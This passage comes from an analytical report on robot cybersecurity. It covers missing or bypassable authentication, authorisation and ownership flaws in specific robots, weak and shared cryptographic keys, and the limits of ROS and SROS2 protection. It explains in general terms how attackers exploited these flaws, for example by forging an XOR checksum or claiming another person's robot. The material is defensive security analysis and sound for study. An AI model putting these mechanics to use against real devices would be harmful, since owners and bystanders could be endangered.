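Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues classed the Hookii debug service as missing authentication (CWE-306). JVN classed the debug services on the Ecovacs robots as active debug code (CWE-489), meaning the manufacturer left a development tool running. The cases are similar, but the first label suggests adding a login and the second suggests turning the service off. IOActive goes further and calls the Hookii service a complete absence of a security boundary.

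MiR's robots had two ROS interfaces that accepted commands without a login, from the robot's wired ports and from its own Wi-Fi. CISA classified this weakness as exposure (CWE-668) in one CVE entry and as missing authentication in another. Alias Robotics assigned the first entry's CVE number and blamed the weakness on "a bad set up", according to the record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database.

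MiR's repairs suggest a way to tell a configuration fault from a missing login. According to MiR's *PSA-004* (2021), the company first used a firewall to block one of the interfaces. In version 3 it disabled both on its fleet-management software, but on the robots it kept the second interface and added a login. Leaving a service on is a configuration fault if the product can do without it, but if the product needs the service, the fault is the missing login. The Hookii debug port is therefore a configuration fault, because owners don't need it to mow a lawn. The Reachy Mini's settings page has both faults. Restricting it to the robot's own computer would keep out other devices on the Wi-Fi, but a malicious program on that computer could still change the robot's instructions.

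The answer affects who can make the repair. An operator can often deal with exposure by putting a robot behind a firewall or on a separate network, but only the vendor can add a login to the vendor's software. MiR's customers have needed both. Even after the repairs, MiR warns that an attacker on the customer's Wi-Fi could still gain access to the second interface. (The same advisory says that the interfaces were not exposed to that network, which is hard to reconcile with the warning.)

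Calling a flaw a configuration fault does not make the operator responsible for it. In theory, a Hookii owner could have logged in through the open debug service and turned it off, but no manufacturer could reasonably expect owners to do that.

### Is security the user's task?

*Robot vulnerabilities, contributing publicly, getting acknowledged and raising the awareness*, a forum post by Alias Robotics, quotes one manufacturer at a 2018 conference as saying of security, "we leave that up to the user". The quote is weak evidence of what the industry thinks, because the manufacturer is anonymous and Alias Robotics sells robot security. On its *Security Advisories* page, MiR disclaims liability for damage that results when customers do not follow its manuals and security recommendations.

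This argument has some merit when the customer is a factory or a university. The vendor cannot see the customer's network or configure its firewall. The customer often has technical staff and an integrator who has read the manual. CISA also directs much of its advice on MiR's robots at users, telling them to keep the robots off the internet and behind firewalls.

Even experts overlook settings, as some researchers learned when they found their own robots online. Campazas-Vega and colleagues observe that buyers of "plug and play" robots often leave the default passwords in place. They give no figures, but home users are probably no more careful than roboticists.

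The argument fails completely when the user cannot change the setting. No Hookii owner could change the password on Hookii's broker. Blocking the mower on the home router would not have disconnected it either, because it had its own cellular connection, which owners had no documented way to disable. Yarbo, another maker of robotic lawnmowers, used the same root password on every unit. Owners could change it, but TechSpot reports that the next firmware update restored the old one. The researcher Andreas Makris could view information from about 11,000 Yarbo devices. Yarbo at first played down the remote access as intentional, according to Information Age's *Hacker hijacks robotic lawnmowers across the world*. It later said it had temporarily disabled its remote diagnostic connections and reset the root passwords, and was moving towards separate credentials for each device.

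It would be fairer for the vendor to ship the robot closed to the network and for the operator to take responsibility for whatever they open. Akingbola and colleagues recommend this for the Reachy Mini, whose settings page would accept connections only from the computer it runs on until someone deliberately changed that. They also recommend requiring a login, so that opening the page to the network would not give everyone on that network access.

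## Missing, bypassed and misapplied access checks

Adding a login to a robot lets it check who sent a request (authentication), but it must also check whether that sender is allowed to make the request (authorisation). Manufacturers have made at least four different errors in these checks, and fixing one does not fix the others.

| Error | What goes wrong | A test that reveals it | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
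| No authentication | Nothing checks who is sending the request | Send a request without logging in | Ghost Robotics Vision 60 |
| Authentication that an attacker can bypass | A check exists, but an outsider can pass or avoid it | Try to get the proof of identity without being entitled to it | Hypershell X |
| Authentication without authorisation | The sender's identity is genuine, but nothing limits what the sender may do | Log in as one customer and request another customer's robot | Shark vacuum cleaners |
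| Authorisation that ignores ownership | Limits exist, but they can favour the wrong person | Reset a robot and see who can claim it | Unitree Go2 |

Ignoring ownership is, strictly speaking, also an authorisation failure, but it has its own row because the repair is different. A cloud service that doesn't check whether a sender may command a particular robot needs a rule requiring that check, while a service that has the rule but lists a thief as the robot's owner needs more accurate records.

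### A robot dog with no login

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory published on 27 July, described three flaws involving version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. The simplest, CVE-2026-12989, is a missing authentication check that scored 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could open its administration page without logging in, then watch the cameras, drive the robot, manage its sensors and trigger its emergency stop.

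INCIBE also mentions a lack of authorisation, which follows because a robot that doesn't identify its users can't give them different permissions. The advisory attributes the flaw to the mobile app, but adding a login screen to the app would not be enough to fix it. An attacker can contact the robot with another program, so the robot itself has to do the checking.

The other two flaws concern sessions, the periods during which a robot treats a connected device as the same user. In CVE-2026-12990, which scored 7.7, the robot allowed several sessions at once without properly checking each device. An attacker with a modified copy of the app could join while the real operator was using the robot, watch the video and partly control the robot. The operator stayed connected and had no sign that anyone else had joined.

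CVE-2026-12991, which also scored 8.7, let an attacker on the local network get between the operator and the robot, disconnect the operator, take control and prevent the operator from regaining it. This was possible because the messages lacked cryptographic protection, so it is as much a communication flaw as an access flaw. A login page would not fix it, because a login at the start of a session does not authenticate messages that someone inserts later.

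All three attacks require a connection to the robot's network. Tenable's *CVE-2025-41110* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the app, 0.27.2, contained the login details for the robot's Wi-Fi and for remote access to its computer, so anyone who took that app apart could have joined the network. It is unclear from the 2026 advisory whether version 5.5.0 had the same problem. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), an attacker could also impersonate the operator's tablet by recording its genuine traffic and imitating it. Strangers could therefore send the Vision 60 commands at least nine months before the administration page was disclosed.

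INCIBE wrote in July that nobody had reported a solution, and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) still listed the flaws as unfixed on 4 December. INCIBE tagged its only link in the official CVE record as a "patch", which could mislead a hurried reader because the link leads to the advisory that reports no solution. In the same record, CISA noted no known exploitation as of 27 July. A supplier of military robots might send fixes to its customers without announcing them, so some units may be safer than the public record suggests.

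### A secret that the cloud gave away

In the code of the Hypershell X exoskeleton's phone app, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a pairing secret, a value meant to show that a phone is entitled to connect. But Hypershell's cloud returned this secret as routine product data to any logged-in user who asked about any exoskeleton, so a stranger with an account could get it.

To request data about a particular exoskeleton, the stranger also needed its identifier. Anyone in radio range could work this out from the address that the exoskeleton broadcasts over Bluetooth. The researchers confirmed that the cloud would then return the owner's email address, the serial number and the complete history of use. Some of these requests did not require a login.

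Hypershell treated knowledge of a device's identifier as permission to see its data, an error that security researchers call an insecure direct object reference. Predictable identifiers are not a problem in themselves, as long as the server checks on every request whether the user may see the device. Random identifiers would have made the attack harder, but they also end up in logs and support emails, so the server would still need to make this check.

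Because the cloud's authorisation failed, the exoskeleton's authentication was easy to bypass. A better design would create a random secret during pairing and store it only on the phone and the exoskeleton. It could also require the wearer to press a button on the machine, which a nearby attacker can't do without physical access.

However, another finding from the same study weakens the evidence for this bypass. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found the pairing secret by reading code, but they also report from connection attempts that any Bluetooth device in range could connect and send commands without pairing. If so, an attacker didn't need the secret, and the exoskeleton is another case of missing authentication. They don't explain how both findings can be true. Perhaps only the app checks the secret.

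The Unitree Go2 provides a clearer example of a bypass. Every phone sends it the same greeting, which anyone who has extracted the shared key can produce. The UniPwn exploit used the same weakness.

Once a phone had connected, by whatever means, the exoskeleton accepted all 177 commands listed in the app, including those for controlling the motors and replacing the firmware. Even a legitimate phone rarely needs that much access, and a safer design would ask for separate confirmation before an update. Hypershell told the researchers that it was not accepting vulnerability reports, and they mention no fix.

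### One vacuum cleaner's certificate

SharkNinja's robot vacuums had much better authentication. A vacuum proved its identity to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with its own certificate, which AWS checked correctly. But SharkNinja had set no sensible limit on what holders of some certificates could do once authenticated.

AWS keeps a record for each connected device, containing its settings and any commands waiting for it. A policy attached to the device's certificate determines which records the device may read and change. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) reports that some Shark certificates had a policy covering the records of every Shark device in the same AWS region (a geographical group of data centres). A record could also contain operating system commands, which the vacuum would run with root access.

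A researcher using the name tokay0 published the flaw on 13 July 2026 in a post called *No Shark is Safe*. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026), tokay0 attacked only vacuums bought for the purpose. The researcher took the certificate from one model and used it to control a second model through the cloud, watching its camera feed as it drove around. The test proved that one unit's certificate worked on another, but such a small sample can't show how many other units were at risk.

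The researcher tokay0 watched the traffic in one AWS region for 24 hours. CyberInsider reports a total of more than 10.5 million messages. They came from the 1.5 million devices mentioned earlier, 44% of which sent replies suggesting that they would run remote commands. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* describes these as replies to a "command probe", which might mean that tokay0 had contacted strangers' vacuums. The Hacker News says tokay0 observed the replies, which fits better with the statement that the researcher tried the attack only on their own units.

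The count doesn't show whether anyone had broken into these vacuums, how many had cameras, or which countries they were in. It also leaves out vacuums that were offline that day or connected to another region, and tokay0 thinks more were at risk than were counted.

It also doesn't show how many vacuums an attacker could have started from. The Hacker News distinguishes "keys", whose certificates had the broad policy, from "targets", which would run remote commands. A vacuum could be a target even if its certificate had proper limits, as was true of the second model that tokay0 tested. Buying a vacuum with a better certificate would therefore not have protected its owner.

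The two accounts contradict each other on the age of that second model's firmware. The Hacker News reports that it was several years newer, and that tokay0 believes SharkNinja had corrected the policy for later units but left the older certificates unchanged. CyberInsider reports that the firmware was older, which would suggest that SharkNinja introduced the mistake later. The difference matters for judging whether the company's practices were improving.

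SharkNinja could have found the error without outside help. AWS's documentation page *Amazon IoT policies overly permissive* advises that a device's policy should generally cover that device and "no or very few other devices". AWS also offers an automatic check for policies that break this rule and rates them as critical.

According to Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026), SharkNinja received the details on 11 March 2026 and fixed the flaw on 20 July, a week after publication. The company says it has "completely addressed" the problem, but did not explain in its short statement what it changed. Owners did not need to install anything because the faulty policy was in the cloud. In *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), Vacuum Wars found no public evidence of attacks on customers. This is only mildly reassuring, because few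 owners would notice a message being sent to their vacuum cleaner.

Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester whom Rogerson quotes, points out that the attack combined several weaknesses. A poorly protected debug connection exposed the certificate, the policy made the certificate valid for other people's vacuums, and the vacuums ran commands from the cloud. The policy was the most important weakness to fix, because it meant an attacker needed to open only one vacuum.

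The DJI Romo vacuums had the same type of error, though the valid credential was a customer's token. Unitree's cloud service had it too. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the service would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in account, a step in the UniBLEed attack on the G1 humanoid, until Unitree added an ownership check in July 2026.

### Deciding whose robot it is

An ownership check is reliable only if the ownership record is correct. Unitree's cloud accepts the first account to claim a Go2, and the robot has no unique secret that could prove the claimant physically has it. Huang and colleagues explain that a claimant needs only the serial number and the ability to imitate the app.

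A stranger nearby could therefore claim a Go2 before its buyer finishes setting it up, whether the robot is new or has just been factory reset. The stranger could also collect the necessary details while briefly in Bluetooth range and register the robot later from somewhere else. The cloud service would then treat the buyer as an unauthorized user.

Taking a robot from a registered owner is harder. The attacker must first control the owner's app or intercept a request from it to release the robot, which the attacker can then resend. The app accepts any server certificate, which makes interception easier. Once the robot is unclaimed, the attacker can register it, and can repeat the process if the owner gets it back.

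The obvious fix is to give each robot a unique secret and require physical contact, such as a long press on a button, before anyone can claim it. This would stop a stranger in the next flat from claiming the robot, but not someone who has physical access to it but should not be allowed to control it.

If a factory reset clears the old owner's registration, a thief can reset a stolen robot and use it. But if the registration survives, an honest buyer of a used robot may need help from a seller who has moved away or died to make it work. Many phone makers keep a phone locked to its previous account after a reset. That seems right for expensive robots too, provided the manufacturer can transfer ownership on proof of purchase, although fraudsters could try to trick support staff into approving a transfer.

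The seller is also at risk, because the Shark vacuums that tokay0 tested stored the Wi-Fi password in readable form along with a map of the home. A seller who removes the vacuum from the app without erasing its storage could be giving both to the buyer. If the seller has copied the vacuum's certificate, changing the name on the account will not disable that copy. A proper transfer has to erase the old data and replace the credentials.

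The owner of a rented robot should not be allowed to do everything with it. A rental company needs to locate its machine and update the firmware, but it should not be able to watch a customer's living room through the camera. The customer needs to drive the robot until the rental ends, without being able to register it as their own or see the previous customer's maps. A single "owner" field in a database can't represent these differences, so each permission needs its own holder and, for a rental, an end date.

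Robots in hospitals, factories and homes have several legitimate users at once. Some may need to watch while another drives, so a robot can't refuse every extra connection. The Vision 60 was too permissive and let an unchecked device join unnoticed. The HOBOT window cleaner, by contrast, allows only one Bluetooth connection at a time but doesn't check who is connecting, so an attacker who connects first can keep the owner out. A sensible compromise is to let one authenticated person drive, show that person who else is connected, and require an explicit handover before someone else takes control.

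### Should an emergency stop need a login?

There is a good argument that anyone should be able to trigger a robot's emergency stop without logging in. A person whose hand is caught in a machine has no time to type a password, and a passer-by who sees the accident has no account. The login service might also be down. An unnecessary stop is usually just a nuisance, but someone can lose a finger if the machine stops too late. This is why factory machines have large red stop buttons that anyone can press.

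The argument is convincing for a button on the robot, because someone has to walk up to press it and other people can usually see who did. It is much weaker for a stop command sent over a network. On the Vision 60, an attacker connected to the internal Wi-Fi could trigger the emergency stop repeatedly from out of sight, which would make the robot of little use for security patrols.

Stopping a robot can also be dangerous. Walking robots fall over when they lose power, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that an attacker in Bluetooth range could turn off the HOBOT's suction while it is attached to a window. To stop safely, the HOBOT has to stop its wheels and keep its suction on. If the stop function cuts all power, leaving it open to strangers lets them cause an accident.

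Much of the disagreement disappears if authentication doesn't require typing a password. A handheld stop button can be paired with its robot in advance and authenticate automatically at each press. The person in danger notices no delay, and a stranger's transmitter can't stop the robot. A passer-by can still press the button on the robot's body, which needs no login. A large or fast robot may be unsafe to approach, so its operator should also put fixed, wired buttons around the area.

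A stop command that required no login would not have solved the Vision 60's most serious control problem. An attacker who can disconnect the operator and alter messages may also be able to block that command. Some robots stop automatically when they lose contact with their operator, but this helps only if the robot can distinguish the operator's signal from the attacker's, which requires authentication.

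Restarting a robot or disabling its stop function should always require authorisation, because nobody needs to do either urgently to save a life. The default password on MiR's older safety controllers defeated this protection.

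## Weak cryptography and shared keys

Access checks usually rely on cryptography, because a password or certificate proves little if an attacker can copy it or work it out. Cryptography should give a robot's messages secrecy (outsiders can't read them), integrity (nobody can change them unnoticed), and proof of origin (the receiver can tell who sent them).

A message can have some of these properties without the others. PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, can sign each message, which provides integrity and proof of origin. But according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the messages remain unencrypted, so anyone listening can read them. Conversely, with some ciphers, an attacker who can't read an encrypted message can still change parts of it, and the receiver will decrypt the altered version without detecting the change.

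### Five common errors

Good cryptographic algorithms are free and well tested, so manufacturers seldom need to invent their own. Their mistakes are mostly in choosing an algorithm or using it.

| Error | How it helps an attacker | What the robot loses |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated algorithm | Known attacks break it at an affordable cost | Secrecy if it is a cipher, integrity if it is a hash function |
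| Predictable randomness | The attacker can guess the keys | Whatever those keys protected |
| Key built into the software | Anyone who unpacks the software has the key | Usually all three properties |
| Home-made cipher | Few experts have looked for its flaws | Usually secrecy, and many such ciphers never checked integrity |
| Disabled certificate check | The attacker can pose as the server | Proof of origin, and then the other two |

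A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. A good one makes it impractical to find two inputs with the same fingerprint, but MD5, which many apps still use, no longer does. Predictable randomness is harder to notice because the key can look random. If a robot generates its key from the second at which it started, an attacker who knows the day has only 86,400 keys to try, however long the key is.

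Hiding a built-in key rarely helps. *IoTFlow* (Schmidt, Tagliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes a camera app whose developers had moved one byte of the key into a separate file. The researchers' automated tool still reconstructed the key.

A certificate check lets an app or robot confirm that it has reached the right server. Without the check, the connection is still encrypted, but an attacker may be at the other end, reading everything and passing it on. The Go2's phone app accepts any certificate, and Mayoral-Vilches found the check disabled in the G1's conversation program too, but did not demonstrate an interception.

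Attackers rarely need to find a new mathematical weakness in an algorithm to exploit these errors. The Go2's set-up messages use AES, a standard modern cipher, but an attacker who has the key doesn't need to break it.

### Why a checksum can't stop a forger

A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from a message and sends with it. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. One of the simplest checksums uses XOR, an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ.

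Suppose a command consists of the numbers 3 (for "drive forward") and 5 (the speed). In binary these are 011 and 101, so the checksum, their XOR, is 110, or 6, and the app sends 3, 5, 6. If radio interference turns the 5 into a 4, the robot calculates 011 XOR 100 = 111, or 7. This doesn't match the 6 it received, so it ignores the command. But an attacker who wants the robot to drive at speed 7 can calculate 011 XOR 111 = 100, or 4, and send 3, 7, 4. The checksum matches, so the robot drives forward at speed 7.

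A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) uses a more complex formula and catches many more accidental errors, but it doesn't stop forgery either, because the formula is public and involves no secret.

MAVLink, a messaging protocol for drones, has both a CRC checksum and an optional signature. The checksum detects only accidental changes, although *MAVSec* (2019) describes it as verifying that nothing altered a message on the way. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the sender creates the signature by hashing a secret key, the packet and a timestamp with SHA-256, then attaches the first 48 bits of the result. An attacker who alters a message can recalculate the checksum, but not the signature without the key. Guessing the signature is impractical, because trying all of the roughly 281 trillion possible values at 100,000 guesses a second would take about 89 years.

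The timestamp prevents replays. A drone rejects a packet that is older than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind its own clock. PX4 has a gap in this protection because most operators switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. When the drone restarts, its stored time typically goes back to when the owner installed the key, so it might accept old recorded packets until it learns the correct time.

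MAVLink's signature is technically a message authentication code. Both sides have the same key, so either could have produced any signed message. A digital signature uses a private key to sign and a matching public key that can only verify signatures. A robot that contains just the public key can recognise its manufacturer's messages but can't forge them, and neither can someone who takes the robot apart and extracts the key.

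PX4 ships with message signing turned off. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) rates the severity of this at 9.3 out of 10, because anyone who can reach the MAVLink connection can send any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone. INCIBE classes the flaw as missing authentication, but it is also a configuration fault, which the owner can fix by installing a key and changing a setting.

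### Almost 13,000 findings in 507 apps

In June 2026 Li and colleagues published the first large-scale count of cryptographic errors in apps for embodied AI systems. They collected 507 Android apps that control or monitor a physical device, decompiled them and set aside most general-purpose libraries. They then searched the remaining code for five types of misuse: weak algorithms, unsafe settings, weak randomness, hard-coded secrets and insecure communication. ("Unsafe settings" includes encrypting each block of data separately, so that identical blocks look identical after encryption.)

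The search produced 12,975 findings, or about 26 per app, but a fairly small group of apps had a disproportionate share of them, so the average is a poor guide to a typical app. The most common types were weak algorithms and insecure communication. Drone and educational-robot apps tended to communicate insecurely, often with no encryption, while apps for cleaning and service robots more often used outdated algorithms.

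To see how many findings were real, the researchers checked 244 by hand and confirmed 197, a precision of 80.74%.

| Type of device | Findings checked | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robots | 87 | 75 | 86% |
| Service robots | 57 | 50 | 88% |
| Drones | 29 | 24 | 83% |
| Industrial and agricultural robots | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Educational and social robots | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Wearable devices | 45 | 29 | 64% |

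If the sample is representative, about 10,500 of the 12,975 findings are real misuses. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9,800 to 11,100. The uncertainty is larger than that because the sample included only findings relevant to controlling a device, and because the accuracy of findings from the same app is probably correlated. The samples for industrial and educational robots are too small to rank those types.

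Precision also doesn't account for the misuses that a search fails to find. Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025), in *From base cases to backdoors*, studied how 20,508 apps for connected devices call two common cryptographic functions. Some developers had written code that appeared to select a safe setting but used a weak one. Others fetched the name of a weak cipher from a part of the app that many tools don't examine. Olaiya and Nadkarni tested popular detection tools on 23 basic ways of writing such calls and found 12 that no tool could interpret. Li and colleagues built their own search, which may do better, but they don't measure how much it misses, so the number of misuses in the 507 apps could be well above 10,500.

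The number of vulnerabilities is probably much lower, though. An app that uses MD5 to name a temporary file contains a weak algorithm but gives an attacker nothing to exploit. In a manual check of 157 misuse warnings in ordinary software, *To Fix or Not to Fix* (2022) found 35 false alarms and another 31 "effective false positives", which were technically correct but not worth acting on. Li and colleagues' introductory example, an app for a four-legged robot, includes hard-coded credentials for a video-player kit, but they don't show that these would let anyone move the robot.

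Their Unitree case is much stronger. Every copy of the company's app for its four-legged robots contained the same AES key and the same initialisation vector, a value that should change with every message so that identical messages look different when encrypted. The researchers recorded a robot's set-up traffic, decrypted it and read the Wi-Fi password. Once on the network, they could make the robot move with forged commands. Unitree acknowledged the flaw and began work on a fix. The key appears to be the same one found in the Go2 audit, and several researchers worked on both studies, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

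### Do robots' special constraints cause these errors?

Li and colleagues argue that the errors result from constraints specific to embodied AI rather than random mistakes by developers. They blame the need for low delay, the need to set up and control robots without internet access, and old software kits from other companies. But they didn't examine ordinary apps for comparison, so their study can't show that these constraints make errors more common.

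The same errors are common in software that has none of the robots' constraints. According to *Supporting Error Chains in Static Analysis for Precise Evaluation Results* (2024), earlier studies found at least one cryptographic misuse in 83% of Go programs and in 52% of Python applications that used cryptography. Those studies used different rules, so their percentages can't be compared directly with those for the robot apps.

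Schmidt and colleagues provide a better comparison, with 9,889 apps for connected devices and 947 popular ordinary apps. Among the apps whose encryption their tool could identify, 35.8% of the device apps used a broken or insecure cipher, compared with 16.6% of the ordinary ones. The gap was much smaller for hard-coded keys, at 57.0% and 50.2%, and both figures are upper limits because some apparent keys may only be placeholders. Device apps do seem worse, but hard-coded keys are not unique to them. Some of the difference may come from the choice of apps, since the ordinary ones were bestsellers and probably had larger development teams.

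The argument about delay is the weakest. A separate key for each robot works exactly as fast as a shared one, so speed can't explain hard-coded keys. It doesn't explain outdated ciphers either. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (2025) describes a simulated test in which drone messages protected by ChaCha20, a modern cipher, flowed almost as fast as unprotected ones, and RC4, an outdated cipher, was among the most demanding tested.

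Speed could still explain why some apps don't encrypt at all, but the measured delays from cryptography are usually small. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019) reports that signing takes 26 microseconds per packet. In flight tests for *AirSwarm* (2025), the Wi-Fi link to a small drone delayed commands by 25.9 milliseconds on average, about a thousand times as long. Video took 174.5 milliseconds, mostly because of compression and limited Wi-Fi bandwidth. Sabouri estimates that a solid set of protections adds 7 to 25 milliseconds to the remote control of a four-legged robot. This would be tolerable for ordinary handheld control, though some of the figures behind the estimate come from other kinds of device.

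Delay is a real concern inside the robot, though not for a phone app that sends "forward" over Wi-Fi. Mayoral-Vilches's *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) found that ROS 2 messages took 1.55 times as long on average with DDS security turned on. That may not matter for a message that normally takes a fraction of a millisecond. But if a robot sends separate commands to 20 joints a thousand times a second, signing them at 26 microseconds each would take up about half of the available time on one processor core. Engineers could reduce this by signing all 20 commands together.

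Offline set-up is a more plausible cause. A new robot has no internet connection, and a key already stored in both the robot and the app makes pairing easy. But a shared key isn't necessary, because there are safe ways to pair offline. PX4 accepts a new signing key only over a USB cable, which requires physical access but no internet connection. A consumer robot could have a unique code printed on its body, which the owner scans with a phone to prove they are next to the robot.

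It also can't explain errors on connections to the cloud, because an app that is talking to a server on the internet is already online. Schmidt and colleagues found addresses using HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's main protocol, in 98.6% of ordinary apps with identifiable remote addresses, but in only 76.6% of device apps.

The best-supported explanation is inherited software. *CryptoGuard* (2018) traced about 95% of the vulnerabilities it found in 6,181 Android apps to libraries packaged with the apps, including some from Google. A robot maker that buys a ready-made kit for video or Wi-Fi set-up can easily acquire the kit's flaws too. This would fit the concentration of findings in a few apps, though Li and colleagues don't report how many findings came from such kits. Inherited flaws are also a problem for ordinary apps.

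Robot makers seem to have adopted the habits of the connected-device industry, which already had these problems, and this may matter as much as any of these causes. *Understanding IoT Security Through the Data Crystal Ball* (2017) studied 323 apps for connected devices and found that almost 60% of those that used encryption implemented it insecurely. *Beware of the App!* (2019) reports that 31% of the apps it examined did nothing to protect their link to the device, and that 19% used hard-coded keys.

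### The G1's home-made encryption

Unitree's G1 humanoid encrypts the configuration files that determine what its master program starts. Mayoral-Vilches analysed this scheme, called FMX, in September 2025. Before storing a file, the software scrambles it in two steps, then adds a header with information such as the file's size.

The inner layer uses a linear congruential generator, a simple formula that produces a sequence of seemingly random numbers. Each number *x* determines the next:

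*x*ₙ₊₁ = (*a* · *x*ₙ + *c*) mod 2³²

Here *a* and *c* are fixed, and "mod 2³²" means keeping the remainder after division by 2³². The software XORs eight bits of each number with one byte of the file and also applies a transformation that Mayoral-Vilches couldn't identify. The starting number, or seed, depends on the individual robot's hardware. Such generators are useful in simulations but unsuitable for secrecy, because anyone who knows the formula and the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. There are only about 4.3 billion possible seeds, so a computer can try them all once the rest of the method is known.

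The outer layer encrypts the result with Blowfish, a 1990s cipher that works on eight-byte blocks. Its 128-bit key is too long to guess in practice. But the master program has to decrypt these files whenever the robot starts, and Unitree put the key inside that program. In a shorter paper on the G1, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report extracting the key from the program and confirming that several G1s shared it. They put its effective strength at zero bits, because an attacker who has the key doesn't need to guess it.

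The shared key is a more serious mistake than using Blowfish to encrypt each block separately. Encrypting blocks separately normally reveals repeated text, but this probably matters less here because the inner layer has already disguised most repetitions.

The researchers completely removed the outer layer of encryption but only partly broke the inner one. They worked out the inner layer's generator but not how the robot calculates its seed, and more than 500 attempts to reconstruct the missing transformation failed. The abstract of the full report says that static keys "enable offline configuration decryption", but its technical chapter, which is more reliable on this point, says that the inner layer prevented complete decryption without access to the robot or its working memory. Both papers also credit the G1 with having no hard-coded secrets, which the Blowfish key contradicts.

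Mayoral-Vilches counts the inner layer's resistance as a success for Unitree and rates the robot's security B+. That seems generous to the encryption. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key, but the inner layer has survived partly because nobody outside Unitree has published the missing steps. Tying the seed to the hardware is a better idea because one robot's seed won't unlock another's files, but hardware identifiers such as serial numbers make poor secrets.

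The encryption prevents owners from changing or disabling the robot's connections to outside servers, because the encrypted files contain the settings for those connections. It may protect Unitree's trade secrets, but it does little for an owner who wants to know where the robot sends its data.

### One key for a whole fleet

Suppose an attacker needs a week to open a robot and extract its key. If a fleet of 10,000 robots shares one key, that week gives the attacker the key to all of them, even if the other 9,999 are guarded. If each robot had its own key, the attacker would have to spend a week on each one.

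Attackers can often get a shared key without opening a robot. Li and colleagues found an app for a service robot that logged in with a private key included in every download. Under mutual TLS, the app and the robot's software were supposed to check each other's certificates, but anyone with the app could use its key to impersonate a legitimate phone. The UniPwn exploit used a Bluetooth key shared by five Unitree models, including humanoids and four-legged robots.

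A manufacturer also can't tell robots apart by a key they all share. If it learns that someone has copied one robot's unique key, it can block that key and leave the other robots working, but blocking a key shared by the whole fleet would disconnect every customer. Unique keys still need limits on what each one can do, and some of the Shark vacuum cleaners' certificates lacked those limits.

Shared keys let any phone pair with any robot, let repair staff swap parts freely, and let the factory install identical software on every unit. Unique keys require an extra production step and a secure record of which key belongs to which robot. Manufacturers can avoid most of the record-keeping by calculating each robot's key from its serial number and a master secret, as long as the master secret never leaves the company. If it were stored in the robots, anyone who extracted it from one could calculate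 the keys of all the others.

Some keys are safe to share. Every robot in a fleet can contain the same public key for checking the manufacturer's signatures on updates, because an attacker who extracts it from a dismantled robot can't use it to sign updates.

Replacing a shared key after a leak is difficult. If the manufacturer changes it in the app first, the app can no longer connect to robots that haven't received the update, including those still in their boxes. If the robots accept both the old and new keys for a while, customers can keep using them, but anyone who has the old key can use them too.

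## Unsafe communication protocols

A protocol is the set of rules that programs follow when they exchange messages. Strong keys protect a robot's messages only if the protocol uses them. An unsafe protocol lets an outsider read, forge or repeat messages even when every program follows the rules correctly, so a developer who searches the code for errors can easily miss the flaw.

This class overlaps with configuration faults because protection is optional in many protocols. If a manufacturer leaves it off, that setting makes the protocol unsafe. ROS 1 belongs more clearly to this class because its standard version has no protection to turn on.

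### How ROS programs find and trust each other

Suppose a ROS 1 robot has a camera node and a navigation node. The camera node registers with the master as the publisher of an image topic. The navigation node looks up that topic on the master, gets the camera node's address and connects to it directly. Neither node has to prove its identity. *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (Sakib, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) cites early research showing that any computer able to reach the master could read sensitive topics or publish its own commands. Developers wrote security add-ons for ROS 1, but few robots used them.

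ROS 2 has no master. Under DDS, each program announces itself on the network and discovers what other programs publish and subscribe to. The middleware then connects programs whose topic names and data types match, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware*. Removing the master eliminated a single point of failure, but it did not establish which programs can be trusted, so an attacker's program can announce itself too.

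*Who Controls Your Robot?*, by Goerke, Timmermann and Baumgart, found that neither version of ROS protects against attackers on the network by default. DDS was still the default middleware of ROS 2 in July 2026, according to Lee and colleagues, although a newer alternative, Zenoh, has had the same top level of support since 2025. Developers still have to turn on DDS's security functions themselves.

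### What SROS2 adds

SROS2 is a set of tools for turning on the security functions of DDS. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) lists five: authentication, access control, cryptography, logging and data tagging. ROS 2 uses only the first three.

For authentication, each program gets a private key and a certificate signed by a certificate authority, which the robot's owner usually runs. For access control, the authority also signs a permission file listing the topics the program may publish or receive. The middleware checks these files when the program starts, and other programs won't exchange protected messages with it if its certificate or permissions are wrong. The middleware then encrypts the messages and detects any changes to them.

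By default, the SROS2 tools encrypt the contents of each DDS message but only sign its outer layer, so an eavesdropper can still see which programs are communicating. *SROS2* (2022), the paper that presents the tools, describes them as encrypting all DDS traffic by default, which is true only of the contents.

### Four flaws in SROS2

In 2022, Deng, Xu and colleagues examined what an attacker could do by controlling a robot with a valid certificate (*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*). They reduced the relevant ROS 2 code to 23 key functions and built a formal model of how these interact. They then used a model checker to search the model for situations that broke any of six requirements, and found four flaws. One requirement was that a program's actual right to publish should always match what the owner had declared.

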